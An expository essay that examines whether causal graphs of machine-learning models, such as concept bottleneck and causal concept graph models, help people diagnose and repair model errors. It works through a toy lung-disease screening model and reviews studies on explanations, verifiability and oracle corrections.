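# Does showing people the causal structure of a model's decisions help them find and fix its errors?

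## What a causal graph of a model shows, and what diagnosing an error requires

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can directly change B. Epidemiologists and social scientists use these graphs to describe the world, with variables like smoking, income and disease. Some machine-learning researchers use them to describe models. The variables are the quantities a model computes on the way from its input to its answer, and the arrows show which quantities are used to compute which others.

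A deep neural network processes its input through many layers of learned numerical weights, and a doctor who looks at those weights learns almost nothing about why the network rated a patient as high-risk. If the steps had names and an order, she could perhaps trace them back, find the one that went wrong and correct it. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, counts the opacity of such "black boxes" among the main obstacles facing machine learning, because it erodes users' trust and impedes "diagnosis and repair", and he argues that causal models can overcome it. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed 51 publications and found a group that makes a stronger claim, that access to a system's causal model already explains the system. Whether it explains the system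 to a person who has to fix an error is a narrower question.

### Causal opacity and causal transparency

*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) makes an unusually explicit version of the claim. It defines *causal opacity* as the difficulty users have in grasping the causal structure behind a model's predictions, and measures it by the questions they can answer. The questions come from Pearl, who sorts them into three levels. Observational questions are about what goes with what, such as whether the patients the model flags tend to be over 50. Interventional questions are about what happens when someone changes something, such as what the model will output if a user fixes the age at over 50. Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have turned out under different conditions, such as what the model would have predicted for a particular patient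 had she been under 50. By this definition, a model is completely opaque if its users can answer only observational questions, and full *causal transparency* requires that they can answer the other two kinds as well.

The definition concerns people. Dominici and colleagues offer an architecture to satisfy it, which builds on an earlier one. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict a set of *concepts* first, which are variables people can understand, such as "bone spur" or "wing colour", and then to compute the answer from those concepts alone. One of their models grades the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays by first predicting ten clinical concepts. If a radiologist realises that the model has recorded an image artefact as a bone spur, she can change that one value, and the model recomputes the grade. *Measuring What Matters* (2026),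 a paper on benchmarks for such models, calls the part that reads the input the *concept detectors* and the part that turns concepts into an answer the *front-end model*.

Dominici and colleagues object that in the causal graph of a concept bottleneck model, every concept points straight at the answer and none points at another concept. A bottleneck model that sets insurance premiums might treat smoking and a customer's other health conditions as separate predictors, so changing "smoker" would leave the health conditions unchanged. A Causal Concept Graph Model also learns arrows among the concepts, with a rule for each concept, so a change to one spreads to everything downstream. They conclude that such a model is causally transparent "by design", meaning that people can trace a prediction back through its named causes, spot biases and correct mistaken steps. In their tests of correction,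 the dataset's labels stood in for the user, so they measured how the model responds to a right correction without testing whether a person could find it.

### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph is one part of a *structural causal model*, which also includes a *structural equation* for each variable that the model determines and outside inputs that feed the equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob's position, from 0 to 3, if the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, it cooks according to the flame. When all three conditions hold and the knob is at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

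An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, bypassing its usual causes. Setting the flame to 1 means replacing its equation with "flame = 1" and leaving every other equation unchanged. This removes the arrows into the flame from the graph. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because changes travel only in the direction of the arrows. Pearl writes this intervention as do(flame = 1).

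Working out a counterfactual about a particular case takes three steps: inferring from what happened which outside inputs must have been present, making the intervention, and recomputing the rest with those inputs held fixed. Carloni and colleagues warn that the word has another use in explainable AI, where a "counterfactual explanation" is the smallest change to an input that flips a model's prediction. A bank can give this kind of explanation without a causal graph, for example by telling a rejected applicant that twice the income would have secured the loan.

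The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that a graph contains strictly less information than its equations. The arrows into "flame" show that gas and igniter both matter, but not whether both are needed or either is enough. This is a large omission for someone looking for an error, as an example below shows.

### The model's graph and the world's graph

Dominici and colleagues distinguish the causal structure of a model's inference from that of the world. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has lung cancer, infers from this that the patient smokes, and infers from the smoking that a heart attack is likely. The arrow runs from lung cancer to smoking in the model, but from smoking to lung cancer in the body. The two graphs can both be correct because they describe different things, but they imply different answers to the same what-if question. Setting lung cancer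 to "no" in the model may also switch smoking to "no", whereas curing a patient's cancer does not make her someone who never smoked. Setting smoking to "no" in the model does not change its prediction of lung cancer.

Anyone who wants to fix a model needs a causal graph of the model itself. Carloni and colleagues report two cases from Zednik and Boelsen that show why. When a bank lets a model decide on loans, a change in the applicant's income changes the actual decision, because the model's output is the decision. When a model estimates a patient's probability of diabetes, finding that a lower weight lowers the estimate does not establish that losing weight would lower the risk. Someone debugging a model is in the same position as the bank's customer, because she wants to know how the model behaves. A doctor may use the same diagram of medical terms to debug the model and then to choose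 a treatment, and could easily mistake an effect on the model's estimate for an effect on the patient.

It also follows that an arrow need not be a fault just because it doesn't match real-world causation. Koh and colleagues suppose that swelling accompanies severe arthritis without causing it. A model can still use swelling as evidence, and correcting a mistaken value for swelling can still improve the model's arthritis grade. Dominici and colleagues add that training on the same data can produce different graphs, with no single correct one to check against. So a user cannot find faults simply by comparing the displayed arrows with a medical textbook, and must judge whether each arrow represents a justified inference.

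### One small model and four faults

An invented model makes the difficulty concrete. It screens patients for high risk of a lung disease. A concept detector, which is a neural network, reads an image and outputs three yes-or-no concepts: S (smoker), C (chronic cough) and A (over 65). Two structural equations do the rest, the first for inflammation (I) and the second for high risk (R):

- I = 1 if 0.6S + 0.5C is at least 0.5; otherwise I = 0.
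- R = 1 if 0.7I + 0.4A is at least 0.6; otherwise R = 0.

The causal graph has arrows from S and C to I, and from I and A to R.

**A misread concept.** The patient is 50, has no cough and has never smoked, but the detector outputs S = 1. The sum for inflammation is 0.6, which passes 0.5, so I = 1. The sum for risk is 0.7, which passes 0.6, so R = 1, and the model flags a healthy person. If a user sets S to 0, the sum for inflammation falls to 0 and I becomes 0. The sum for risk then falls to 0 as well, and R becomes 0. Designers of such models have this case in mind, and the graph works well for it, because the error is in a single named value that the user can check by asking the patient. The arrow from S to I also means that the user doesn't have to correct I separately. In a flat bottleneck model that read inflammation directly off the image, both I and R could have stayed at 1 after the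 correction.

**A wrong equation.** Another patient, also 50 and without a cough, does smoke. The display again shows S = 1, C = 0, A = 0, I = 1, R = 1. Suppose this disease causes inflammation only in smokers who also have a chronic cough. The threshold for I should then be changed from 0.5 to 1.0, which only smoking and a cough together can reach (0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1), and the right output for this patient is R = 0. Setting S to 0 would also produce that output, but it would falsely record that she doesn't smoke, and the next smoker without a cough would get the same wrong result. The arrows are identical with either threshold, so a user who sees only the diagram can't tell the two rules apart, and even a user who sees the equations has to know which threshold is right.

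In the same equations, age never changes the output. If I = 0, being over 65 adds 0.4, which is not enough to reach 0.6, and if I = 1, the sum already exceeds 0.6. On the strict definition, there should be no arrow from A to R. But software that draws an arrow for every term in an equation would include one, and a reader of the diagram would reasonably believe that age affects the model's output.

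**An arrow that should not exist.** Suppose next that the sum for R contains one more term, 0.6T, where T = 1 if the image carries the tag of a particular scanner. Training could produce such a term if the hospital had used that scanner mostly for its sickest patients. A healthy non-smoker with no cough then gets R = 1 from the tag alone, since 0.6 reaches the threshold. The detector has read every concept correctly, including T, but the arrow from T to R is wrong. Setting T to 0 would correct the result only for this patient, so the remedy is to remove the arrow. A causal graph may be most useful for this kind of error, because a user who knows what the tag is has good reason to object to the arrow as soon as she sees it. The outputs alone might not have revealed the problem, since a patient with I = 1 gets R = 1 with or without the tag. Dominici and colleagues describe a similar case, a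 model that uses gender to predict income and income to predict heart attacks, and they argue that its transparency lets users verify the unfairness and cut the link.

**A fault in the image encoder.** In this example, the term 0.6T is removed again, but the encoder, the network that turns pixels into concepts, has learned to output S = 1 whenever the tag is in the picture. A non-smoker from that scanner comes out with S = 1, C = 0, A = 0, I = 1, R = 1. The user can set S to 0 and get the right output for this patient, but she will have to make the same correction for the next one. The displayed graph begins at the concepts and leaves out the pixels, so she would need to look at many misread patients together to suspect the scanner. Routine testing may also miss the fault. Koh and colleagues note that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still score high concept accuracy if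 the validation data are skewed.

Causal Concept Graph Models have a related gap. Each variable can also depend on a vector of uninterpreted numbers that the encoder computes from the image. Dominici and colleagues omit this vector from their printed tables of learned rules for simplicity, and they acknowledge that it may alter predictions in particular instances. A user who follows a printed rule may therefore reach a different prediction from the model's. This is a concern about *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output.

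The misread smoker, the real smoker and the non-smoker from the tagged scanner produce the same display, and every what-if question about the displayed variables has the same answer for all three. The first needs a corrected value, the second a new threshold and the third a retrained detector. Telling them apart requires information from outside the graph about whether the patient smokes, how the disease works and which machine took the picture.

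### The steps of a diagnosis, and what studies measure

Diagnosing an error means noticing that an output is wrong, locating the step in the model that made it wrong, and identifying what would correct it. The repair comes afterwards and is often someone else's job. A radiologist can change a concept value herself, but changing a threshold requires access to the model's code, and retraining a detector requires a developer with data.

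People can manage one step without the others. A clinician who knows her patient well may be certain that R = 1 is wrong but have no idea where the mistake arose. An engineer may trace the mistake to the equation for I but not know what the threshold ought to be. Someone can even correct an output without any diagnosis by overwriting R with 0, but this helps only one patient and leaves the fault in place for the rest. Koh and colleagues' example of the radiologist and the bone spur begins after she has realised that the spur is an artefact. She has already noticed and located the error, so the model only has to accept her correction.

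Studies of explanations use several different measures, and these do not all test the same step.

| Measure | What the person does | Step of diagnosis it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | Guesses what the model will output or do next | None directly; it tests knowledge of the model's behaviour, which may help with locating |
| Error detection | Judges whether a given output is right or wrong | Noticing |
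| Repair | Changes a value, an equation or an arrow, after which the experimenter checks the outputs | Prescribing and carrying out; locating as well, if the person chooses where to make the change |
| Self-rated understanding | Reports how well she understands the model, or how much she likes the explanation | None |

Forward prediction comes closest to the definition of causal transparency, since a user who can answer what-if questions can say what the model will do. In the small model above, someone with the two equations would correctly predict that the model gives R = 1 for the real smoker with no cough. The model would be wrong about the patient, but nothing in the task would prompt the user to notice. Conversely, a doctor who has the patient's history can reject an output that she could not have predicted.

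Detecting an error requires the missing comparison between what the model did and what it should have done. A participant who rejects every output catches every error, so a study has to count the correct outputs that people reject as well as the wrong ones they catch.

Repair can be the most demanding measure, but much depends on who chooses what to repair. *Measuring What Matters* notes that the value of interventions depends on which concepts and cases people are asked to consider, and its test procedure selects the concepts by a rule, up to a fixed budget. If a procedure gives a person the faulty concept and asks for its true value, it has already located the error for her. Some tests don't involve a person at all. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) has a section headed "Human Intervention", but its main experiment raises the value of every concept that the dataset's labels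 mark as present in an image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. This is good evidence that the named concepts influence the output, but no person identified any errors, and the edits made 2.67% of the previously correct predictions wrong.

An *oracle correction* is a test that replaces wrong concept values with the dataset's true labels. It measures how much a perfect repair of those values would achieve. This repair would completely fix the error for the misread smoker, but would do nothing for the real smoker with no cough, because her concept values are already true and the threshold needs to change.

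Self-ratings are the easiest data to collect, but they are the least direct evidence of whether people can diagnose a model's errors. Carloni and colleagues quote Holzinger and others' definition of "causability" as the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding "with effectiveness, efficiency, and satisfaction". Satisfaction is only one of these three criteria, and it can vary with things unrelated to the model, such as the format of the explanation. In a pilot study by Taschdjian, which Carloni and colleagues also describe, participants preferred causal explanations to the alternatives when presented as charts but liked them least when presented as text.

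## What can be settled by argument alone

Some claims about causal graphs follow from what a graph is, so a reader can check them without an experiment. Supporters argue from such claims that a graph should make errors easier to find. Sceptics derive a limit that applies to every explanation of a model, even a complete and perfectly faithful causal graph.

### Reasons to expect a benefit

The most concrete argument is that a graph shortens the search for an error. In the terms of *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022), a variable's *parents* are the variables it directly depends on, and its *ancestors* are its parents, their parents, and so on. A variable's value depends only on its equation, its parents' values and any outside input. If the value is wrong, the equation or the outside input is at fault, or a parent's value is also wrong, and the same reasoning applies to that parent.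 The search can therefore be limited to the variable and its ancestors. An engineer who finds a wrong value in a variable with five ancestors has six variables to inspect, even if the model has 40.

A doctor can then use interventions to test a guess. In the small lung-disease model above, she might suspect that the model has misread a smoker's age. If she switches A (over 65) from 1 to 0, R (high risk) stays at 1, so a misread age can't be the reason for the flag and she can check other explanations.

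Another argument is that a simpler model used to explain an opaque network may not be faithful to it, meaning that the two may disagree. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should avoid this problem by using models they can read directly. Carloni and colleagues found a causal version of this position in their survey, the claim that access to a system's causal model already explains the system. One of their examples is a system by Zapaishchykova and others that grades pelvic fractures. A neural network extracts findings from CT scans, and a Bayesian network, which is a graph with a table of probabilities for each variable, combines them with the patient's age. A clinician who doubts the grade can look at the findings that went into it.

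This removes the worry about a mismatch between explanation and model. It is less clear whether it also makes the model's mistakes visible, and the history of AI gives some reason for doubt. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes the first expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from explicit rules and explained a decision by listing the rules that led to it. These traces left out the system's general goals and strategy. Later designers added them, and some tried to have the system work out what the user already knew. Critics still found that the explanations lacked the rationale behind each step. Someone looking for a faulty rule needs that rationale, because a trace can show that the program inferred inflammation from smoking without showing why anyone should accept the inference. Čyras and colleagues conclude that being symbolic is hardly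 enough to make a system explainable.

### When the search does not narrow

The ancestor argument is valid, but it rules nothing out when every other variable is an ancestor of the one that looks wrong. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, every concept feeds into the answer, so a wrong answer could come from any of them. The same is true of the small lung-disease model, where S (smoker), C (chronic cough), A and I (inflammation) are all ancestors of R and there are no other variables. The doctor can rule something out only if she first notices that I is wrong, since A is not an ancestor of I. The argument therefore helps most when people can spot a mistake partway through the computation, or when the model has several outputs that depend on different variables, and it may help little when they see only that the final answer is wrong.

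A correct intermediate value doesn't show that the steps before it were correct either. Suppose the model misreads a smoker's throat-clearing as a chronic cough. The variable I would have been 1 anyway because of the smoking, so the mistake changes nothing for this patient, and a search that works backwards from wrong values won't find it. The same mistake could still cause a false alarm for a non-smoker.

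The argument also holds only if the graph shows every influence. If a variable depends on something the graph leaves out, like the uninterpreted numbers in a Causal Concept Graph Model, the fault can lie outside the listed ancestors. But a graph that shows every influence can become unreadable. Carloni and colleagues concede that a graph with hundreds of variables holds too much information, though they note that a decision tree with hundreds of nodes has the same problem.

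Interventions have a different limitation. They identify what caused an output but not whether there was an error, because correct outputs respond to interventions in the same way. Setting S to 0 changes R from 1 to 0 both for the real smoker without a cough and for the misread non-smoker, so the doctor needs other information to tell whether S is wrong.

### A limit on every explanation of a model

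Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, turned this dependence on outside knowledge into a general result. They use four ingredients:

- f is the true labelling, which assigns the right answer to every input X.
- g is the model, which assigns a prediction to every input.
- z is the model's error: z(X) = 1 if f(X) and g(X) differ, and 0 if they agree.
- H is what the person knows or believes about the task, such as where the prostate lies in a scan. It may be mistaken.

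A review of 32 studies of how people understand models found that every quantitative measure of behaviour was about f, g or z. Forward prediction, for example, measures how well people know g, while judging whether an output is wrong measures how well they know z. The distinction matters because software computes explanations from g.

Chen and colleagues' central theorem states that once a person has seen the model's prediction, an explanation derived from g alone cannot further improve her understanding of f or z unless she brings some H to it. They prove this with d-separation, a rule for determining from a causal graph which variables carry no further information about each other once certain others are known. Given the input and the model, the explanation carries no further information about the right answer.

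A simpler argument reaches the same conclusion. Suppose two hospitals use the small lung-disease model to screen for different diseases. The first hospital's disease inflames the lungs of every smoker, while the second's inflames only the lungs of smokers with a chronic cough. Each hospital sees a 50-year-old smoker without a cough. The model outputs R = 1 both times, which is right at the first hospital and wrong at the second. Since g is the same, the graph, the equations, the displayed values and the answers to all what-if questions are also the same. A reader who knows nothing about either disease has no basis for giving different verdicts, so her verdict will be wrong at one of the hospitals.

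This argument would hold even if the explanation were precise and complete, or if the reader had the model's entire source code. Making the explanation more faithful therefore cannot solve the problem, because even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only g, and whether g is wrong also depends on f.

The result doesn't rule out people learning about the model from explanations. Chen and colleagues prove separately that when the prediction is hidden, an explanation can help someone guess it. They imagine an alien who knows no human language and watches a program sort articles by topic. If the program highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that this string of symbols goes with the label "sports", and may become good at predicting the program's labels without knowing whether they are right.

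### Testing the assumptions

Chen and colleagues assume that a model's prediction is the best it can make from the information it contains, so its explanation can't reveal anything that would have improved the answer. Real models need not satisfy this assumption. For example, a network might have separate detectors for "over 65" and "under 40" that both output 1 for the same patient. A reader can tell from the meaning of the words, without medical knowledge, that at least one value is wrong, and this would be true at either hospital. Showing intermediate values therefore has an advantage over showing only the answer, because it can reveal contradictions. But the contradiction doesn't show which detector failed, or whether the final output is wrong.

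Low confidence is a weaker signal. For the smoker without a cough, the sum for inflammation is 0.6, just above the threshold of 0.5, but the margin is the same at the hospital where the model is right. A narrow margin is evidence of error only for someone who knows that narrow margins have been associated with mistakes before, and finding that out requires comparing past outputs with the truth. Even then, if the model is right on 55% of such cases, its answer is still more likely to be right than the opposite one. A reader without medical knowledge could use confidence to decide which cases an expert should check first, but not to overrule the model.

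The theorem also covers only explanations computed from the model alone. A developer can avoid this limit by adding information about f or z, as Chen and colleagues recommend. In their example, a program that detects fake hotel reviews highlights the word "Chicago" and could also report that it is 90% accurate when that word matters. A causal graph could include similar information, such as each concept detector's error rate on cases with known answers. This information would help a reader find mistakes, but it would come from testing the model against the truth, not from its causal structure.

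The remaining option is for the reader to supply H, and this is where the case for causal graphs is strongest. A doctor using a model to diagnose a patient may not know whether the patient has the disease, but she can find out whether the patient smokes, and the graph connects the two questions. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of knowledge that an explanation can help people use. People may know that a factor is irrelevant, as when a model uses race to predict reoffending, or that a relationship runs the wrong way. Both kinds apply directly to arrows and equations.

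Such knowledge can be mistaken. In the dataset of Chicago hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is related to whether a review is honest, though most people would say the city's name has nothing to do with it. Paid writers produced the fake reviews, and people making up a visit tend to leave out specific details such as the neighbourhood. A user who removed an arrow from "Chicago" to "fake" on principle might make the program less accurate on those reviews, but she might be right to remove it if the program is going to judge reviews from elsewhere. She can't tell from the graph alone whether to remove it.

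For debugging, Chen and colleagues assume that developers know the right answers (f), so they learn more about the model's errors (z) by learning more about its decisions (g). They add that knowing whether the model is right on one case may not be particularly useful to a developer, who wants to know how far a bug extends and whether it needs fixing. The limit is therefore no argument against giving graphs to people who have the relevant knowledge. But if an experiment finds a benefit, that benefit applies to a particular combination of graph and reader, and it may disappear with readers who know less.

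### An experiment on what readers bring

Chen and colleagues also tested how people's beliefs affect their response to explanations. They recruited 242 paid participants in the United States, all adults, through the website Prolific. Each participant judged whether each of eight people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Each profile showed the person's education and age, an AI prediction, and an explanation that highlighted one of these two features. The researchers constructed the predictions and explanations themselves to control which ones fitted common beliefs about income. For 106 participants, they replaced "education" and "age" with "feature A" and "feature B" and showed the values as numbers, so that these participants had little knowledge of the task to draw on. The other 136 saw the ordinary labels.

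Participants who saw anonymous features agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw ordinary labels. (An appendix gives rates for the anonymous group that average only about 45%, but these figures match the standard deviations of the answers, so the column is probably mislabelled.) Chen and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance on the AI by people without intuitions. Alternatively, the participants who saw ordinary labels may mostly have been following their own views. Half of the predictions contradicted the belief that education matters more than age and raises income, so someone who held this belief and ignored the AI would still agree with it 50% of the time, which is close to the rate for that group.

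A second comparison better isolates the effect of the explanation. It uses the 70 participants who said beforehand that income rises with both education and age and that education matters more. When the prediction matched their beliefs, they agreed with it 90.71% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% of the time if it highlighted age. Only the explanation differed in a relevant way, so it accounts for the drop of about seven percentage points. Agreement fell much further, to 25.00% and 22.14%, when the predictions contradicted participants' beliefs, but Chen and colleagues caution that this could have happened even if people had ignored the explanations.

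The experiment supports the claim that people judge an explanation by what they already believe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the theorem. Its relevance to error diagnosis is also limited, because it measured agreement rather than accuracy. A participant who came to disagree with a prediction because the AI had highlighted age may have been rejecting a correct answer. Participants also saw only a single highlighted feature as the explanation, with no graph or equations to explore.

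### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) note in *In Search of Verifiability* that many studies have given people an AI recommendation with an explanation, and that in most of them the explanation failed to make the person and the AI together do better than either alone, a result called *complementary performance*. They argue that an explanation can produce complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation.

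Their model case is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws its path, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less time than searching. She can catch the AI's mistakes this way even if it is less accurate than she is. By contrast, highlighted words in a film review may be the ones that led a program to call the review positive, but the reader still has to read the rest to know whether it is.

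Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's recommendation. In 21 of those, the person and AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three, people did as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. In all five cases where the explanation did enable verification, the team outperformed both the person and the AI. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification after the results were known. The five cases also involve mazes and question answering, where checking may be easier for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

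By this standard, a causal graph can work like the path through the maze if the user can check each step. In the lung-disease model, she would have to confirm the three concept values and accept both equations. If these all hold and the graph omits nothing, the output follows. The concept values are often easy to check. The equations are harder, since training produced the threshold of 0.5 and few doctors would have an opinion on whether it should be 1.0. Even an excellent rule can fail in a particular case when chance affects the outcome, as in Fok and Weld's example of predicting whether someone will commit another crime.

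Two problems they describe for ordinary explanations also apply to graphs. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason. For the smoker at the second hospital, the model reads S, C and A correctly and the arrow from smoking to inflammation looks sensible, but the values it computes for I and R are both wrong. An AI can also be right for a bad reason. A user who rejects an output because she finds a misread concept may be rejecting a correct answer, just as an illegal path through a maze does not prove that no legal path exists.

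Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. The path through the maze lets a person check the answer even if the AI found it in some other way. This can't be right for diagnosis, because an engineer who follows an unfaithful explanation will look for the fault in steps the model never took. Fok and Weld limit their claim accordingly, saying that explanations that expose a model's reasoning may well be useful for debugging. Their argument therefore applies to noticing an error but not to locating it, which requires a faithful explanation.

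### Choosing what to show

A complete graph is also more than most people would call an explanation. Halpern and Pearl argue in *Causes and Explanations* that what explains an event to someone depends on what she already knows. If a doctor knows that a patient never smoked, the useful explanation of R = 1 is that the model has recorded the patient as a smoker. A doctor who knows that the patient does smoke learns nothing from this, and needs to be told that the model counts smoking alone as enough for inflammation. The full graph and its equations contain both facts, but don't show which one the doctor is missing.

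Beckers offers formal rules for shortening an explanation, though he selects by conciseness rather than by what the listener knows. In his sense, a good explanation names the fewest values that guarantee the outcome, and the variables that must not be tampered with for the guarantee to hold. He illustrates the second part with a bank that approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, where savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and a deposit of 2,500 has savings of 25,000, so she falls short by 25,000. An income just above 85,000 would be enough, because her savings would rise too, but only if she doesn't spend the extra savings. An explanation that left out this condition could lead her to spend them.

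The same warning applies to corrections. Changing S from 1 to 0 corrects the output for the misread non-smoker only if the model then recomputes I. If a colleague has already held I at 1 by hand, the output stays the same, and the doctor may wrongly conclude that smoking was not the problem.

Conciseness alone does not determine which explanation to give the doctor. When smoking (S) and cough (C) are both 1, Beckers' definitions allow the smoking, the cough, or the inflammation as equally good explanations of R = 1. A doctor who knows about the cough but not the recorded smoking would want to hear about the smoking, yet Beckers' rules do not favour that explanation. Beckers also assumes that the machine-learning model agrees with the causal model of the world on every observation, so his examples contain no errors to diagnose.

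Fitting an explanation to the listener can make errors harder to find. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, treat understandability and faithfulness as independent qualities, and note that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it matches what they expect. Software that chose explanations for their clarity could then favour those that confirm the user's beliefs. They add that a faithful explanation can mislead just as badly if the user misreads it. For someone looking for an error, the most useful fact is often one that conflicts with her expectations, such as a non-smoker recorded as a smoker. A display that hides such facts for simplicity would remove the evidence she needs.

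## Tests in which the correct labels stand in for the user

An explanation may help only people who already know something about the task, so one way to study a causal graph is to assume a user who knows everything. Oracle corrections do this by replacing the model's concept values with the true labels. Dominici and colleagues tested their Causal Concept Graph Models this way, and the results depend on how the models work.

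### From pixels to a causal graph

If any concept may depend on any other, the dependencies can form a loop. For example, a model might use lipstick to predict whether someone is wearing makeup, and makeup to predict whether she is wearing lipstick. Dominici and colleagues avoid this during training by giving the model two copies of every variable, including the final answer. The model makes a provisional prediction of each variable from the image alone, which is the first copy, then computes each second copy from the first copies of the other variables.

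For a photograph of a face, the computation has four steps:

1. An encoder network turns the pixels into two vectors (lists of numbers) for each variable. For "wearing lipstick", one vector represents the image on the assumption that the person is wearing it, and the other on the assumption that she isn't.
2. A small network reads the two vectors and outputs a probability, p, that the variable is true. This is the provisional guess.
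3. The model mixes the vectors in proportion to the guess, as p times the "true" vector plus 1 − p times the "false" one. Researchers call the mixture a *concept embedding*.
4. For each variable, another network takes the embeddings of the other variables, multiplies each by the weight of its arrow, and outputs the final value. A weight of 0 means that there is no arrow.

The model learns the arrow weights along with everything else, starting from a measure of how uncertain one label remains once another is known. It drops any arrow whose weight falls below a threshold, and the training objective penalises loops. If B is the table of squared arrow weights, k the number of variables and I the identity matrix, the penalty is Tr((I + βB/k)^k) − k, where Tr adds up the diagonal. The matrix power combines the weights along routes through the graph, and its diagonal covers the routes that return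 to their starting point. With two variables and β = 1, the value Dominici and colleagues used, a single arrow gives a penalty of 0, while arrows of weight 1 in both directions give 0.5. If a loop of weak arrows survives training, the software deletes the weakest until the loop is gone.

Without loops, the model no longer needs two copies of everything. It first uses the image to compute the variables that have no incoming arrows, then computes their children, and so on down to the answer. The rule that computes each child from its parents is that child's structural equation. To make a rule readable, Dominici and colleagues list every combination of parent values with the model's most frequent prediction for each one in the training data.

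Training also prepares the model for corrections. While it learns to predict one variable, the true labels replace its guesses about the others. Another term in the objective rewards large effects on other variables when a concept is switched on or off. This term raised the average effect from 6.89 to 17.53 percentage points on dSprites, a collection of simple drawn shapes, but brought no increase on photographs of faces. A strong response to corrections is therefore partly a result of training and can't be attributed to the graph alone.

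### Correcting a concept and blocking a path

The main results come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for attributes such as smiling and wearing lipstick. The model predicts the person's gender. In the graph it learned, arrows run from smiling and high cheekbones to "heavy makeup", from there to "attractive", and then to "wearing lipstick". The printed rule for "male" is that the person wears neither lipstick nor heavy makeup. Dominici and colleagues attribute these arrows to known biases in the dataset. An auditor would want to know about the arrows, and an accuracy score would not have revealed them.

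When a user corrects a concept, the model switches to the vector for the true value and recomputes everything that depends on that concept. Under the printed rules, changing "heavy makeup" from no to yes also changes "attractive" and "wearing lipstick" to yes and "male" to no.

The second operation, *blocking*, cuts one variable's influence on another. If A affects C only through B, a user can fix B at a chosen value, which removes the arrow from A to B. She then changes A and checks that C stays the same. For example, she would fix "attractive" to stop makeup from influencing the model's judgement about lipstick.

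To test corrections, Dominici and colleagues first disturbed the inputs so that the models made more mistakes. They then corrected concepts one at a time and measured accuracy on the variables they had not corrected. On CelebA, the causal model's accuracy on these variables rose by about 15 percentage points after seven corrections. The ordinary concept bottleneck model and the *concept embedding model*, which also uses vectors but has no arrows among its concepts, came close only after the software had corrected every concept. On the final answer alone, the causal model needed three or four corrections to reach the accuracy that the other two models reached after ten or eleven.

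Dominici and colleagues also report that corrections improved the accuracy of other concepts by up to about 25 points. The axis on their CelebA chart is marked only up to 10, so the larger figure may come from another dataset or be a mistake. The competing models necessarily score zero on this measure because none of their concepts feeds into another.

Some of the difference between the causal models and their rivals could come from the order in which the software corrected the concepts. In the rival models, it began with the concepts that the model had predicted worst, an order that Shin and others had found highly effective in 2023. In the causal models, it began with the concepts that had the most descendants. The gain was smaller on simple tasks with few concepts, and it varied considerably between training runs because each run could produce a different graph.

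The results for blocking look even more decisive. Dominici and colleagues measured how much changing one concept altered the final answer before and after blocking. In the causal model, 0% of the effect remained on all four datasets, compared with about 98% in the ordinary bottleneck model on CelebA. These percentages are relative to the effect before blocking, so they don't show how large that effect was.

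| | Black box | Concept bottleneck | Concept embedding | Causal concept graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all variables, CelebA | 79.55% | 79.00% | 79.17% | 78.23% |
| Effect before blocking, CelebA (points) | – | 5.58 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Effect after blocking, CelebA (points) | – | 5.46 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy over all variables, dSprites | 99.53% | 99.55% | 99.48% | 99.44% |
| Effect before blocking, dSprites (points) | – | 0.64 | 2.43 | 34.13 |
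| Effect after blocking, dSprites (points) | – | 0.64 | 2.43 | 0.00 |

Blocking eliminated an effect of 34 points on dSprites, which makes it a better demonstration than CelebA, where the causal model had almost no effect to remove. The effect after blocking is zero by design in both cases, because changing A can't change C once someone has cut every path between them. The experiment confirms that the software follows the diagram. On CelebA, the causal model was only 1.3 points less accurate than the black box.

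### A graph that matches the world

The graph learned from CelebA describes the model rather than the real causes of attributes such as wearing lipstick. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a weakness, because graphs learned this way capture associations in the training data, including accidental ones. Their method sets the graph before training the model. An algorithm searches the data for causal structure and leaves a connection undirected where the data can't determine its direction. A language model with access to relevant documents then gives each undirected connection a direction or deletes it. The software asks it each question ten times and uses the most common answer.

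How well the language model corrects the algorithm's graph depends on the subject. On a dataset about signals between proteins, whose true graph has 17 arrows, the algorithm alone made 17 mistakes and the language model reduced them to 7. On a weather-forecasting dataset with 66 true arrows, there were 22 mistakes both before and after the language model's corrections. The flat graph of an ordinary bottleneck model had more mistakes on both, with 23 on the protein dataset and 117 on the weather dataset.

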